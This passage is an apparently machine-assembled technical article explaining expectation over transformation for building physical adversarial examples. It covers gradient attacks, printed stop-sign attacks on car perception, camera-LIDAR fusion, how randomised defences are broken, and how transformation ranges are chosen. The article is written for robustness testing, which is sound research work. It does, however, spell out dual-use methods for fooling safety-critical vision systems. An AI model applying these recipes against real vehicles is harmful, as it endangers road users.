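# Expectation over transformation for physical adversarial examples, and why it is hard to apply to LIDAR and other fused sensor data

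## Adversarial examples, cameras, LIDAR and sensor fusion

Expectation over transformation (EOT) is a method for making adversarial examples that keep working in the physical world. An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output, such as a photograph of a cat with small pixel changes that make an image classifier output "desktop computer". Many such alterations are fragile. If someone prints the picture and photographs it from further away, the classifier may well output "cat" again. EOT addresses this by optimising the alteration for its average effect over many randomly sampled viewpoints, lighting conditions and noise levels. This is fairly simple with a single camera, because software can easily rotate, scale or brighten an image. Many self-driving cars also carry LIDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Sampling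 is much harder with both sensors, because each simulated change must alter the image and the laser data together, as a single physical event would.

### How a gradient finds an adversarial example

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported that a barely perceptible change to an image could make a neural network misclassify it. They found the change by maximising the network's prediction error. The same change could fool a second network trained on different images.

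The search uses the same calculus that trains the network. Training relies on a loss function $J(\theta, x, y)$, a number that is large when a network with weights $\theta$ gives a poor answer for an image $x$ whose correct label is $y$. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights gives the direction in which to nudge each weight so that the loss falls. An attacker leaves the weights alone and takes the gradient with respect to the pixels, which shows whether brightening or darkening each pixel would raise the loss. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) turned this into a one-step recipe, the fast gradient sign method:

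$$x' = x + \epsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Every pixel moves up or down by the same small amount $\epsilon$. One network from that period misclassified 89.4% of inputs altered this way, with an average confidence of 97.6%. To get a particular wrong answer, an attacker replaces $y$ with that class and subtracts the step instead of adding it.

Projected gradient descent takes many small steps where the fast method takes one:

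$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\Big(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of changes the attacker may make, such as any change of at most $\epsilon$ per pixel. After each step, the projection $\Pi$ brings the image back within those limits. If a pixel starts at 120 and $\epsilon$ is 8, it may end anywhere from 112 to 128, and a step that takes it to 130 is cut back to 128. (The "descent" in the name is descent on the negative of the loss.) Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, ran the procedure from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do much better. Their evidence came from two datasets of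 very small images, but the method became the standard benchmark attack, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as such.

Both recipes need the gradient, so they require white-box access, meaning access to the model's internals. A black-box attacker doesn't have this access. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues, 2019) describes the common workaround, which is to build the example against a model the attacker does have and hope that it transfers to the target. White-box attacks are stronger, and they are the natural choice for people testing their own systems, since they already have the model.

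### The dispute over physical attacks, 2016–2017

All of this assumes that the attacker can feed exact pixel values to the model. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) dropped that assumption in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*. They altered images to fool the image classifier Inception v3, printed them on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone, and ran the classifier on the photographs. With the fast method and $\epsilon = 16$ (on a pixel scale of 0 to 255), the classifier's top prediction was correct for 36.4% of the photographed adversarial images, compared with 79.8% of the photographed clean ones.

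Kurakin and colleagues took the adversarial images that fooled a classifier in digital form and measured the share that it classified correctly after they were printed and photographed. They called this share the destruction rate. It was 12.5% for the fast method at $\epsilon = 16$. For an iterative method that pushed each image towards its least likely class, it was 72.2% at the same $\epsilon$ and about 90% at $\epsilon = 4$. Iterative methods make subtler changes, which printing and photographing destroy more easily.

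The photographers held the phone roughly straight at the page, and software used markers in the corners to warp each picture back to its original square. This made the test easier, because it removed most of the tilt and change of scale before the classifier ran. Even when the camera faces the page directly, whether a perturbation survives may depend on the equipment and the attack. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the print test on six images with a newer phone, and printing destroyed the plain digital perturbations.

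Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015) had already found a hint that geometry would be a problem. In *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, they took images carrying the smallest perturbation that caused an error and cropped them to the object before classifying. The crop raised AlexNet's top-5 accuracy (the correct label is among the first five guesses) from 0.5% to 78.0%, almost exactly its score on clean images. They argued that a network learns from its training images to tolerate shifts and rescaling of objects, but not of the perturbation. Later papers cite this work as evidence that adversarial examples fail when the viewpoint changes, but it is evidence only about digital crops and shifts, because Luo and colleagues took no photographs. They also used the smallest perturbations that caused an error, which are the easiest to undo.

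In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues tested attacks on the YOLO object detector in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*. They printed altered stop signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. For an iterative attack, the destruction rate (the share of adversarial images that stopped fooling the detector) rose from 32% at 0.5 metres to 86% at 1.5 metres. They also fixed printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. The detector mistook one altered sign for a sports ball in two frames and identified it correctly in the rest. They argued that a majority vote over the frames would defeat such an attack, since a car photographs a sign many times on approach.

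The title claimed more than the experiments supported. At 1.5 metres the detector found only 28% of the unaltered signs, so the 86% is based on few cases. Angle was examined in a single small test at about 20 centimetres, where one camera angle made the detector label an altered sign a toilet. In an attack built against a separate sign classifier, the fast method's perturbation worked better at 1.5 metres than at 0.5. The data support only the claim that each perturbation has a range of distances at which it works. Lu and colleagues ended with the right question, whether anyone could construct examples that are adversarial under most viewing conditions.

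Athalye (2017) replied within days in *Robust adversarial inputs*, a post OpenAI published on 17 July. Athalye conceded that standard attacks can fail under small changes, since enlarging an adversarial cat picture by a factor of 1.002 restored the correct label. Athalye then optimised the picture to fool the classifier across randomly rescaled, rotated, shifted and noisy versions of itself, and the result stayed adversarial under new random draws of the same changes.

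Researchers also disputed which kinds of system these attacks had fooled. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, in a pattern optimised over synthetic changes and photographs taken at various distances and angles. In video from a moving car, the model gave the stickered sign the wrong class they had chosen in 84.8% of frames. This model was a classifier, which gives one label to a picture already cropped to the sign. A detector has to find the sign in the whole scene first, and it draws its boxes inexactly. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran two detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the published images and videos, and both found the altered signs about as well as unaltered ones. Lu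 and colleagues suspected that close cropping had removed most of the effect of scale and slant, much as the corner markers had in the 2016 print test.

Two months later, the sceptics answered their own challenge in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017). They made three stop-sign patterns, each optimised to lower Faster R-CNN's average score over frames from a dozen videos of a camera approaching a sign. All three reliably fooled the detector when pasted digitally into video. When printed, two worked only occasionally, and the third, which had by far the most extreme markings, did better. *ShapeShifter* (2018) also fooled a detector with printed signs, again with changes that a person would probably notice.

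Both camps were partly right, because perturbations optimised for one fixed image tend to fail when the view changes, but robust ones do exist. The robust ones need larger, more visible changes, especially when the target is a detector rather than a classifier. EOT is the general method that came out of this. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) included variation in viewpoint, lighting and noise in the optimisation, and extended the method from flat images to 3D-printed objects. *AdvScene* (2026) still describes EOT as the technique commonly used for this problem in work on physical attacks.

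### What a camera and a LIDAR record

A camera records a grid of coloured pixels but not distance. Light from every point along one line of sight lands on the same pixel, so a small object nearby and a large one far off can produce the same picture, and software has to infer the distance. According to *SARFusion* (2026), this ambiguity still affects camera-based 3D detectors, especially with distant, partly hidden or weakly textured objects.

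A LIDAR sends out a laser pulse in a known direction and times the echo. The light covers the distance $d$ twice, so $d = ct/2$, where $c$ is the speed of light and $t$ is the delay. An echo after 200 nanoseconds means a surface 30 metres away. The direction and distance give one point in space. The sensor also records the echo's strength, which depends partly on how well the surface reflects the laser's wavelength, but it doesn't record colour. The full set of echoes forms a point cloud, which is in effect a list of entries $(x, y, z, \text{strength})$.

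A LIDAR sensor sends out beams in directions fixed by its construction, and the beams spread apart as they travel. Two beams 0.2 degrees apart hit a surface about 3.5 centimetres apart at 10 metres and about 17 centimetres apart at 50 metres, so a distant object returns only a few points. The sensor can still collect millions of points per second in total, and many detection networks first sort them into a grid of cells and work with summaries such as the average height and return strength in each cell.

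### Fusion, calibration and the security assumption

Each sensor supplies what the other lacks, and sensor fusion combines them into one estimate of the scene. To do that, the system must know which pixel and which laser point belong to the same spot in the world. Calibration provides the link: it is the measured position and orientation of each sensor relative to the others. Write the orientation as a rotation $R$, the offset as a vector $t$, and the camera's own geometry (focal length and image centre) as a matrix $K$. A LIDAR point $p$ then projects into the image as

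$$\begin{pmatrix} a \\ b \\ w \end{pmatrix} = K(Rp + t), \qquad (u, v) = \left(\frac{a}{w}, \frac{b}{w}\right)$$

where $(u, v)$ is the pixel. The division by the depth $w$ is the step at which distance drops out of the image.

A system can use that formula to attach image information to LIDAR points. *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (2025), a review of fusion techniques, gives PointPainting as an example. An image network first scores each pixel for what it probably shows (car, pedestrian, road), and the system copies those scores onto the LIDAR points that project to that pixel. A 3D detector then processes the enriched points. This is early fusion, in which the data are merged before detection. It depends heavily on calibration, and *DepthFusion* (2025) notes that it is sensitive to alignment errors. If $R$ is off by one degree, a point 30 metres away lands about half a metre to the side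 and may pick up the scores of whatever stands next to the object.

In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and the system merges only their results, usually bounding boxes. The merging step may be another network or a set of hand-written rules for matching and priority. *DecoratingFusion* (2025) describes late fusion as reliable, because it can keep operating when only one sensor works, but also as the coarsest way to combine the data and often the least accurate. Intermediate fusion falls between early and late fusion and merges the features that the separate networks compute along the way. Papers apply these labels inconsistently. Frustum PointNet, which finds an object in the image and then searches the matching wedge of the point cloud, is classed as early fusion in *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* and as late fusion in *DecoratingFusion*. What the system merges, and when,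 is therefore a better guide to judging a robustness test than the label. An altered image can corrupt the enriched point cloud directly in an early design, whereas in a late design the LIDAR detector's result stays intact and the outcome depends on how the merging step resolves a disagreement.

Fusion is also seen as a defence. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (Cao, Wang et al., 2021) states the assumption behind this view: an attacker does not, or cannot, attack all the sensors at once, so some fusion algorithm could always rely on the untouched sensor to correct the result. The attacks known at the time made this plausible. A sticker changes an object's colours but not its shape, so it barely alters the point cloud, while laser pulses fired at a LIDAR had no demonstrated effect on camera-based detection. But even if some algorithm could rely on the untouched sensor, the one in a given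 car may not, because it has no independent way to determine which sensor that is. The assumption also fails if a single physical object can mislead both sensors. The paper tests this possibility by altering an object's shape, which changes both the image and the point cloud.

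## The objective and how it is optimised

Athalye and colleagues designed EOT for a single camera, and it is easiest to follow there. They started from the ordinary white-box attack on one image:

$$\underset{x'}{\arg\max}\ \log P(y_t \mid x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x'-x\|_p < \epsilon, \quad x' \in [0,1]^d$$

The original image $x$ is a list of $d$ pixel values between 0 and 1, and $x'$ is the altered version. $P(y_t \mid x')$ is the probability the classifier gives to $y_t$, the class the attacker has chosen, and "arg max" means the $x'$ that makes the expression largest. The first constraint keeps the size of the change below a budget $\epsilon$, measured for example as the largest change to any one pixel ($p = \infty$) or the straight-line distance between the two images ($p = 2$). The second keeps $x'$ a valid image. Most classifiers train on the loss $-\log P$, so raising $\log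 P(y_t \mid x')$ is the same as lowering the loss for the attacker's class. Projected gradient descent can lower this loss within the constraints.

### Averaging over transformations

In a physical attack the classifier receives a photograph of $x'$, which EOT represents by $t(x')$, where $t$ is a transformation. One $t$ might rotate the image by 12 degrees, darken it slightly and add a particular pattern of noise. The transformation distribution $T$ contains all the transformations under consideration, with their probabilities. EOT maximises the average over $T$:

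$$\underset{x'}{\arg\max}\ \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(y_t \mid t(x'))\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[d(t(x'), t(x))\big] < \epsilon, \quad x' \in [0,1]^d$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}$ is the average over transformations $t$ drawn from $T$, and $d$ measures the distance between two images. The same $x'$ appears in every term, because the attacker prints one sign and can't reprint it for each photograph.

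Averaging log-probabilities heavily penalises views in which the attacker's class gets a very low probability. Suppose one alteration gives that class a probability of 0.9 in one view and 0.001 in another, while a second alteration gives it 0.3 in both. The first has the higher average probability, about 0.45 against 0.3. But its average log-probability is −3.5 against −1.2, so the second scores better under EOT, even if 0.3 isn't enough to make the attacker's class the top prediction in either view. The objective therefore differs from adversariality, which is the share of sampled views in which the model outputs the attacker's class. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves this share unchanged, so it provides no useful gradient. Testers instead optimise the average log-probability and then measure adversariality on fresh draws from $T$.

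EOT also changes how the attack measures the size of an alteration. It uses the expected perceived distance, $\mathbb{E}[d(t(x'), t(x))]$, which compares the altered and original inputs after applying the same transformation to both. This makes a large difference when $x$ and $t(x)$ are different kinds of thing. If $x$ is the pattern of colours on a 3D object and $t(x)$ is a picture of the object, the distance measures how much the alteration changes what a camera would record. A change to the underside adds nothing to the distance in a view from above. If the object is far away, many points on its surface shrink into one pixel, and fine detail may average out.

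A strict limit on this average is awkward to enforce. Keeping each pixel within a fixed range only takes clipping, but there is no equally simple operation for an average distance over many rendered views. Athalye and colleagues therefore turned the limit into a penalty (the Lagrangian form of the problem), as Carlini and Wagner had done in an earlier attack on single images:

$$\underset{x'}{\arg\max}\ \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\Big[\log P(y_t \mid t(x')) - \lambda\, \big\|\mathrm{LAB}(t(x')) - \mathrm{LAB}(t(x))\big\|_2\Big]$$

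The number $\lambda$ sets how heavily the objective penalises visible change. LAB is a colour space that describes each colour by its lightness and its position on two colour axes. Pairs of colours that are the same distance apart in LAB look roughly equally different to a person. The only remaining hard constraint is that pixel values stay between 0 and 1.

A penalty doesn't guarantee any particular limit on how much an image changes. The same $\lambda$ may leave one image barely changed and another obviously altered, so a test report should give the measured distances as well as $\lambda$. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (Nicolae, Sinn and colleagues, 2018) describes the Carlini and Wagner attack as applying the constant to the adversarial term instead of the distance, and using a binary search to find the smallest value that works. Athalye and colleagues used one fixed $\lambda$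 for all their flat images. For each 3D object and target class, they tried four values and kept the example with the smallest $\lambda$ that still gave more than 90% adversariality on 100 held-out transformations. As written, that rule favours strong examples over subtle ones, since a smaller $\lambda$ allows more visible change.

### Estimating the gradient

Nobody can compute the average over $T$ exactly when $T$ contains infinitely many transformations. But the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients, so a random sample gives a usable estimate:

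$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_{x'} \Big[\log P(y_t \mid t_k(x')) - \lambda\, d(t_k(x'), t_k(x))\Big]$$

At each step, the algorithm draws $K$ new transformations $t_1, \dots, t_K$, applies each one to the current $x'$, and runs the classifier on the results. For each transformation, it backpropagates through the classifier and the transformation to get the gradient of the objective with respect to the pixels of $x'$. It then averages the $K$ gradients, moves $x'$ a small step in the direction of the average, and clips it to valid pixel values.

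The backward pass must include the transformation. If $t$ rotates the image by 90 degrees, the gradient at the top left of the rotated image belongs to a different corner of $x'$. Differentiating through $t$ is easy for flat images, because the transformations Athalye and colleagues used have the form $t(x) = Ax + b$, a matrix multiplication plus a constant.

Nicolae and colleagues implement EOT as a wrapper around a classifier. The wrapper returns predictions and gradients averaged over a set number of random transformations, so a standard gradient attack such as projected gradient descent can run on the wrapped classifier as it would on any other.

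The estimate is right on average but noisy. Ye, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *DIGN*, give its expected squared error for independent draws:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat{g} - \mu\|_2^2 = \frac{V}{K}$$

Here $\mu$ is the true average gradient and $V$ measures how far the gradients for single transformations scatter around it. Halving the typical error takes four times as many samples. The noise matters most when the views disagree about which way to change the pixels, because $V$ is then large and $\mu$ is small. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) also warns of high variance, and recommends using the signs of the gradients with momentum, which carries over part of the direction of earlier steps.

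The number of samples needed depends on the target. Recent measurements come from attacks that must handle random processing inside the defence or a stand-in for it. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports a large improvement from one sample to five, but little more from ten, which took much longer to run. *DRIFT* (2025) reports continued gains against its defence. Going from 5 samples to 20 lowered robust accuracy (the share of attacked images still classified correctly) by about 6 percentage points when each pixel could change by up to 1/255, and by about 19 points at 4/255 to 8/255. At 8/255, going from 10 samples to 20 accounted for 6.3 of those points. A tester who stops at five may therefore overestimate a model's robustness. A simple safeguard is to double the number of samples, $K$, and check whether the score changes.

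### Rendering a textured object

A digital 3D object has a mesh, the triangles that give it its shape, and a texture, the colours laid over them. In the 3D version of EOT, $x$ is the texture. The transformation $t$ places the object at some angle and distance, lights it and computes the picture. Differentiating through a full rendering program would be laborious, but Athalye and colleagues found a shortcut. Once the pose, lighting and other settings are fixed, each pixel in a simple rendering is a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant:

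$$t(x) = Mx + b$$

The matrix $M$ has one row for each picture pixel and one column for each texture pixel. If a picture pixel falls halfway between two texture pixels and the light dims the surface to 80% of its brightness, that picture pixel's row contains 0.4 for each of the two texture pixels and 0 for all the others. A picture pixel that shows only background has a row of zeros and takes its colour from $b$. Standard renderers already compute which point of the texture lands on which pixel, so Athalye and colleagues modified one to return this information.

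The gradient with respect to the texture follows from the chain rule:

$$\nabla_x \log P(y_t \mid Mx + b) = M^{\top}\, \nabla_z \log P(y_t \mid z)\Big|_{z = Mx + b}$$

The classifier supplies a gradient for every pixel of the picture $z$. Multiplying by $M^{\top}$ (the matrix $M$ with its rows and columns exchanged) assigns each pixel's gradient to the texture pixels that contributed to that pixel, in proportion to their weights. Texture pixels on the far side of the object contribute nothing to the picture, so they get a gradient only from poses in which they are visible.

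$M$ and $b$ are valid for only one pose. If the object turns by a few degrees, each picture pixel shows different texture pixels, and the renderer has to recompute both. Because this took a lot of computation, Athalye and colleagues reused up to 80% of each 40-pose batch at the next step, adding at least 8 new poses each time. At 80% reuse, a pose stays in the batch for five steps on average. Each gradient still averages over 40 poses, but consecutive gradients share much of their sampling error, so the errors cancel out more slowly than they would with 40 new poses at each step.

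The shortcut works for colour but not for shape, because moving a corner of the mesh changes $M$ itself, and the formula gives no gradient for that change. This makes the shortcut unsuitable for most attacks on LIDAR.

### Why a wider distribution needs a larger perturbation

A two-pixel image shows how averaging over transformations reduces an attacker's gain. Suppose a model computes the score $3a - b$ from pixel values $a$ and $b$, and an attacker who wants a high score may change each pixel by at most 0.1. The best change for this one view is $(0.1, -0.1)$, which raises the score by $0.3 + 0.1 = 0.4$. Now suppose that half the time the two pixels swap places before they reach the model. When they are swapped, the score is $3b - a$, and the same change lowers it by 0.4.

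The gradient is $(3, -1)$ without the swap and $(-1, 3)$ with it, which averages to $(1, 1)$. The EOT optimum therefore raises both pixels by $0.1$, which increases the score by $0.3 - 0.1 = 0.2$ in either view. This is half the $0.4$ gain from attacking one view alone. If the model outputs the attacker's class only after the score rises by $0.4$, a limit of $0.1$ per pixel is enough for one view, but the attacker needs $0.2$ per pixel to succeed in both.

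Ye and colleagues give the general rule, for changes small enough that the model behaves almost linearly. Write $g_t$ for the gradient under transformation $t$, and $\|\cdot\|_1$ for the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. With a limit of $\epsilon$ per pixel, the largest average gain from one shared change is

$$\epsilon\, \big\|\mathbb{E}_t[g_t]\big\|_1, \quad \text{compared with} \quad \epsilon\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[\|g_t\|_1\big]$$

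if the attacker could tailor a separate change to every view. In the example these are $0.1 \times (1 + 1) = 0.2$ and $0.1 \times (3 + 1) = 0.4$. The shared gain can never exceed the tailored one, and it shrinks as the gradients for different views cancel each other.

Sometimes the gradients from the two views cancel completely. If the weights are $(1, -1)$ instead of $(3, -1)$, the gradients are $(1, -1)$ and $(-1, 1)$, and their average is zero. A change of any size that helps in one view does equal harm in the other, so no attack can work in both.

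The same alteration must work under every transformation in $T$, so adding transformations can't make it easier to find and usually makes it harder. Athalye and colleagues found that making an image robust to rotations of up to 30 degrees takes a smaller perturbation than making it robust to rotation, shifting and rescaling together. Textures for 3D objects generally needed larger changes than flat images. The average LAB distance per pixel was $5.9 \times 10^{-3}$ for the textures and $5.6 \times 10^{-5}$ for the flat images, about a hundredfold difference. This comparison is rough because the two experiments used different source images and chose $\lambda$ differently. Athalye and colleagues also predicted that a printer with more accurate colours would have allowed subtler adversarial objects, because $T$ had to include the printer's colour errors.

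They also give an extreme case in which EOT must fail, where the transformation replaces every pixel with a random value between 0 and 1. Nothing of $x'$ survives, so no alteration can have any effect, and the classifier couldn't recognise the unaltered image either. This suggests a practical upper bound on $T$, because a tester learns little from views in which the model already fails on the original object.

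The probabilities in $T$ affect the result as well as its range. Suppose the swap in the two-pixel example happens only one time in five. With the weights $(3, -1)$ the average gradient is now

$$0.8\,(3, -1) + 0.2\,(-1, 3) = (2.2, -0.2)$$

and the best change is $(0.1, -0.1)$ again. Its average gain is 0.24, compared with 0.2 for $(0.1, 0.1)$, but it fails in every swapped image. The logarithm in the real objective reduces this problem, since very low probabilities count heavily against an alteration, but it doesn't remove it. A good average can still hide a group of uncommon views in which the attack never works.

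A tester can't safely avoid the difficulty of a wide $T$ by narrowing it, because EOT gives no guarantee about transformations outside $T$. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, tested JPEG compression as a defence for an AI model that answers questions about photographs. Their first set of attacks included one optimised to survive compression at quality levels from 60 to 95. With compression at quality 20, the model's accuracy under these attacks was 66.9%. It fell to 57.1% when they added an attack optimised over levels from 10 to 95. Adding an attack to a worst-case test can't raise the score, so the drop alone is weak evidence that the wider range mattered. But at quality 50, much closer to the original range, the added attack lowered accuracy by only 0.8 points, so the wider range made more difference at the quality level further outside the original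 one.

### Defences that transform the input at random

Some defences randomly resize, shift or add noise to each image before classifying it, so that an attacker can't know exactly what the classifier will receive. An attacker using EOT can handle this in the same way as an unknown camera angle, by sampling transformations from the distribution the defence uses and optimising for the average.

Such defences can look strong against an attack that uses only one random draw per step. In the original two-pixel example, a single draw gives the gradient $(3, -1)$ or $(-1, 3)$. A step that follows the signs then raises one pixel and lowers the other, but the attacker needs to raise both. Averaging over enough draws gives a gradient that raises both.

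Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used EOT to break several published defences. In one, Xie and colleagues enlarged a 299-pixel-wide image by a random amount and placed it at random on a 331-pixel-wide background, which allows about 12,500 combinations of size and position. They tested the defence against an attack on a small, fixed set of these combinations, and the classifier kept 32.8% accuracy. They dismissed an attack on a much larger set as "computationally impossible". EOT draws a new sample at each step, so it doesn't have to go through every combination. It reduced accuracy to 0.0%, even when an attack counted as successful only if it fooled the classifier ten times out of ten. Another defence randomly switched off parts of the network, and its designers had tested it with a single gradient step. With ten samples per step,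 EOT also reduced its accuracy to 0%, using pixel changes of at most 0.031 on a scale of 0 to 1.

Researchers now usually test a random defence by including its randomness in the attack. Lin and colleagues did this for an AI agent that chooses products on a simulated shopping page, with random noise added to the page as a defence. The agent kept 39.6% accuracy against attackers who didn't know about the noise, but only 12.1% when the attack averaged over two noise draws at each step. The team scored the attacks on fresh noise. They also ran the attack for three times as many steps to see whether it had converged, and tested whether accuracy rose when the attacker was allowed larger changes, which would be a sign of misleading gradients.

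Researchers still dispute whether EOT is a strong enough test, especially for diffusion purifiers, which add noise to an image and then use an image-generating model to remove it along with any perturbation. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023) recommended projected gradient descent with EOT, with gradients computed through the whole defence where memory allows. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Liu and Wei, 2025) reports that a later test of this kind reduced one purifier's measured robust accuracy on a standard set of small images from 70.64% to 46.84%. In Liu and Wei's own experiments, robust accuracy was 71.9% under projected gradient descent alone, 59.3% with EOT, and 23.7% when they fixed the random noise so that the attack and the test used the same draw. They argue that EOT can overstate robustness because it optimises the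 attack against an average of many versions of the model, while the test uses a single new version.

Their fixed-noise test corresponds to the tailored change in the two-pixel example, which gains 0.4, while EOT searches for the shared change, which gains 0.2. The 23.7% shows how much protection remains when the attacker can predict the noise. An attacker who can't predict it has to use a shared change, so EOT is the more realistic test of a random defence whose draws are secret. It is also the right test for physical attacks, since the attacker doesn't choose the camera angle. A weak search can still overstate the protection. *TARO* (2026) reports that an attack using smooth, low-frequency changes and 20 EOT samples reduced two standard diffusion purifiers to 0.0%. That attack wasn't held to the usual per-pixel limit, so its result isn't directly comparable with the 59.3%.

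Ye and colleagues propose a defence that makes the attacker's search harder. They train small added components under random noise, after which the gradients for different noise draws point in almost unrelated directions. The average absolute cosine between these gradients (1 for parallel, 0 for perpendicular) was 0.02, compared with 0.43 for a model with noise but no such training. Without the filter they add in the final version, robust accuracy fell from 74.9% with 5 EOT samples to 70.3% with 20 and 68.7% with 30. With the filter, it fell only from 80.5% with 5 samples to 79.7% with 30. Unrelated gradients can protect a model by making the shared gradient $\mu$ small, which limits what any single perturbation can achieve, and by making the scatter $V$ large relative to $\mu$, which only means that the attacker needs more samples. The unfiltered model's accuracy was still falling at 30 samples,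 so part of its apparent robustness was due to the attack using too few samples.

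## Choosing the viewpoints, lighting and noise to sample

Before running EOT, a tester has to decide which physical effects to sample, how far each may vary and how likely each value is. Athalye and colleagues pointed out that sampling the true distribution would require modelling every physical phenomenon perfectly. They instead used what they called a "crude approximation" of rendering and photography, and suggested modelling these processes more precisely if someone needs a stronger guarantee.

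### The original ranges

They published separate ranges for flat images, simulated 3D objects and 3D objects they intended to print. In the table, colour values run from 0 to 1, distances and shifts of 3D objects are in the renderer's own units, and a dash means they list no range.

| Transformation | Physical effect | Flat image | Simulated 3D object | Printed 3D object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Camera nearer or further away | 0.9 to 1.4 | — | — |
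| Camera distance | Camera nearer or further away | — | 2.5 to 3.0 | 2.5 to 3.0 |
| Rotation | Turn of the camera or object | −22.5° to 22.5° | any | any |
| Translation | Object off-centre | anywhere in the frame | −0.05 to 0.05 | −0.05 to 0.05 |
| Background, per channel | Surroundings | — | 0.1 to 1.0 | 0.1 to 1.0 |
| Lighting, added | Overall lightening or darkening | −0.05 to 0.05 | — | −0.15 to 0.15 |
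| Lighting, multiplied | Stronger or weaker light | — | — | 0.5 to 2.0 |
| Colour, added per channel | Printing error | — | — | −0.15 to 0.15 |
| Colour, multiplied per channel | Printing error | — | — | 0.7 to 1.3 |
| Gaussian noise (standard deviation) | Camera noise | 0 to 0.1 | — | 0 to 0.1 |

The ranges for printed objects add lighting, colour error and camera noise to the simulated ones. (Athalye and colleagues also mention varied lighting for the simulated objects, but give no range for it.)

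"Rotation" means different things in different columns. A flat image rotates only within its own plane, so all of it stays visible and it never slants away from the camera. A 3D object can rotate to show any side to the camera, and the renderer computes the perspective. The range of distances is much narrower than the range of angles, since an object at 3.0 looks only about 17% smaller than at 2.5. An attack that works on this distribution therefore works from all sides, but not necessarily from far away.

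They drew each parameter independently, and all except the noise uniformly. Both choices affect which views the attack is optimised for. A brightness multiplier drawn uniformly between 0.5 and 2.0 brightens the picture in two draws out of three, although halving and doubling the light are equally large steps for a camera. A tester mainly interested in dusk would need to make the low values more likely. Independence is also unrealistic, because dim light usually makes a camera noisier, and distant objects appear smaller and less detailed. Independent draws produce too few views that are dim, noisy and distant at once, and an attack may fail in those views.

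### How recent ranges differ

Three recent papers show how much the choice of ranges varies. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, optimised patterns around the border of a traffic sign to fool sign classifiers. Cools, Maathuis and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers*, made patches, suitable for clothing, that stop a classifier from recognising a person. *AdvScene* used patches on everyday objects and road signs. The next table compares their ranges with the original ranges for printed objects.

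| | 3D-printed object (2018) | Traffic-sign border (2025) | Clothing patch (2025) | Object or road-sign patch (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation | any | ±15° | ±20° | ±20° |
| Size | distance 2.5 to 3.0 | ×0.9 to 1.1 | ×0.25 to 1.25 | ×0.7 to 1.25 |
| Slant | from the 3D renderer | — | shear of ±0.7 | random perspective, strength 0.06 |
| Brightness | ×0.5 to 2.0, then ±0.15 | ×0.8 to 1.2 | ±0.1 | ×0.75 to 1.25 |
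| Contrast | — | ×0.9 to 1.1 | ×0.8 to 1.2 | ×0.75 to 1.25 |
| Colour | ×0.7 to 1.3, ±0.15 per channel | — | — | ×0.75 to 1.25 |
| Noise | up to 0.1 | — | 0.1 | up to 0.1 |
| Other effects | background colour | — | fabric creases | gamma, cropping, blur, JPEG compression, lower resolution |
| Views per step | 40 | 4 | — | 8 |

The recent papers vary brightness far less than the original did, and they limit rotation, which makes sense for signs and shirts that normally stay upright. The largest difference is in the range of sizes. The clothing patch has to work over a fivefold range, while the traffic-sign range corresponds to moving from 10 metres away to about 12. Ji and colleagues attack a classifier, so cropping to the sign removes much of the change in size. But cropping can't restore the detail that a distant sign loses, and none of their ranges covers that loss.

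These differences make success rates hard to compare between papers. Cools and colleagues report rates from 40.04% to 99.97% on four classifiers, but only for patches they pasted into the test images at 30% to 60% of the image's size.

*AdvScene* tested how wide the ranges should be by placing patches in 3D reconstructions of real scenes and moving a virtual camera around them. Patches optimised without EOT hardly worked away from the original view. Rotations of up to 5 degrees and changes of 5% in size and colour helped slightly, and the ranges in the table helped much more. Still wider ranges (30 degrees, sizes from 0.6 to 1.4 and colour changes of 35%) brought no consistent further gain. The number of views per step rose with the ranges, from 4 to 8 to 16, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of wider ranges from that of a less noisy gradient.

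In the same experiment, geometric changes accounted for most of the benefit. Patches optimised only against blur, noise and compression, or only against lower camera resolution, succeeded in almost no views. But the tests varied the camera's position, direction and zoom, not the lighting, and no patch was optimised against lighting changes alone. The result shows that a patch must be optimised against geometric changes to survive them, but it offers little guidance on how much lighting variation a tester should include.

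### One pixel under changing light

A simple lighting model multiplies each pixel value $x$ by a factor $m$, adds an offset $a$, and clips the result to the valid range:

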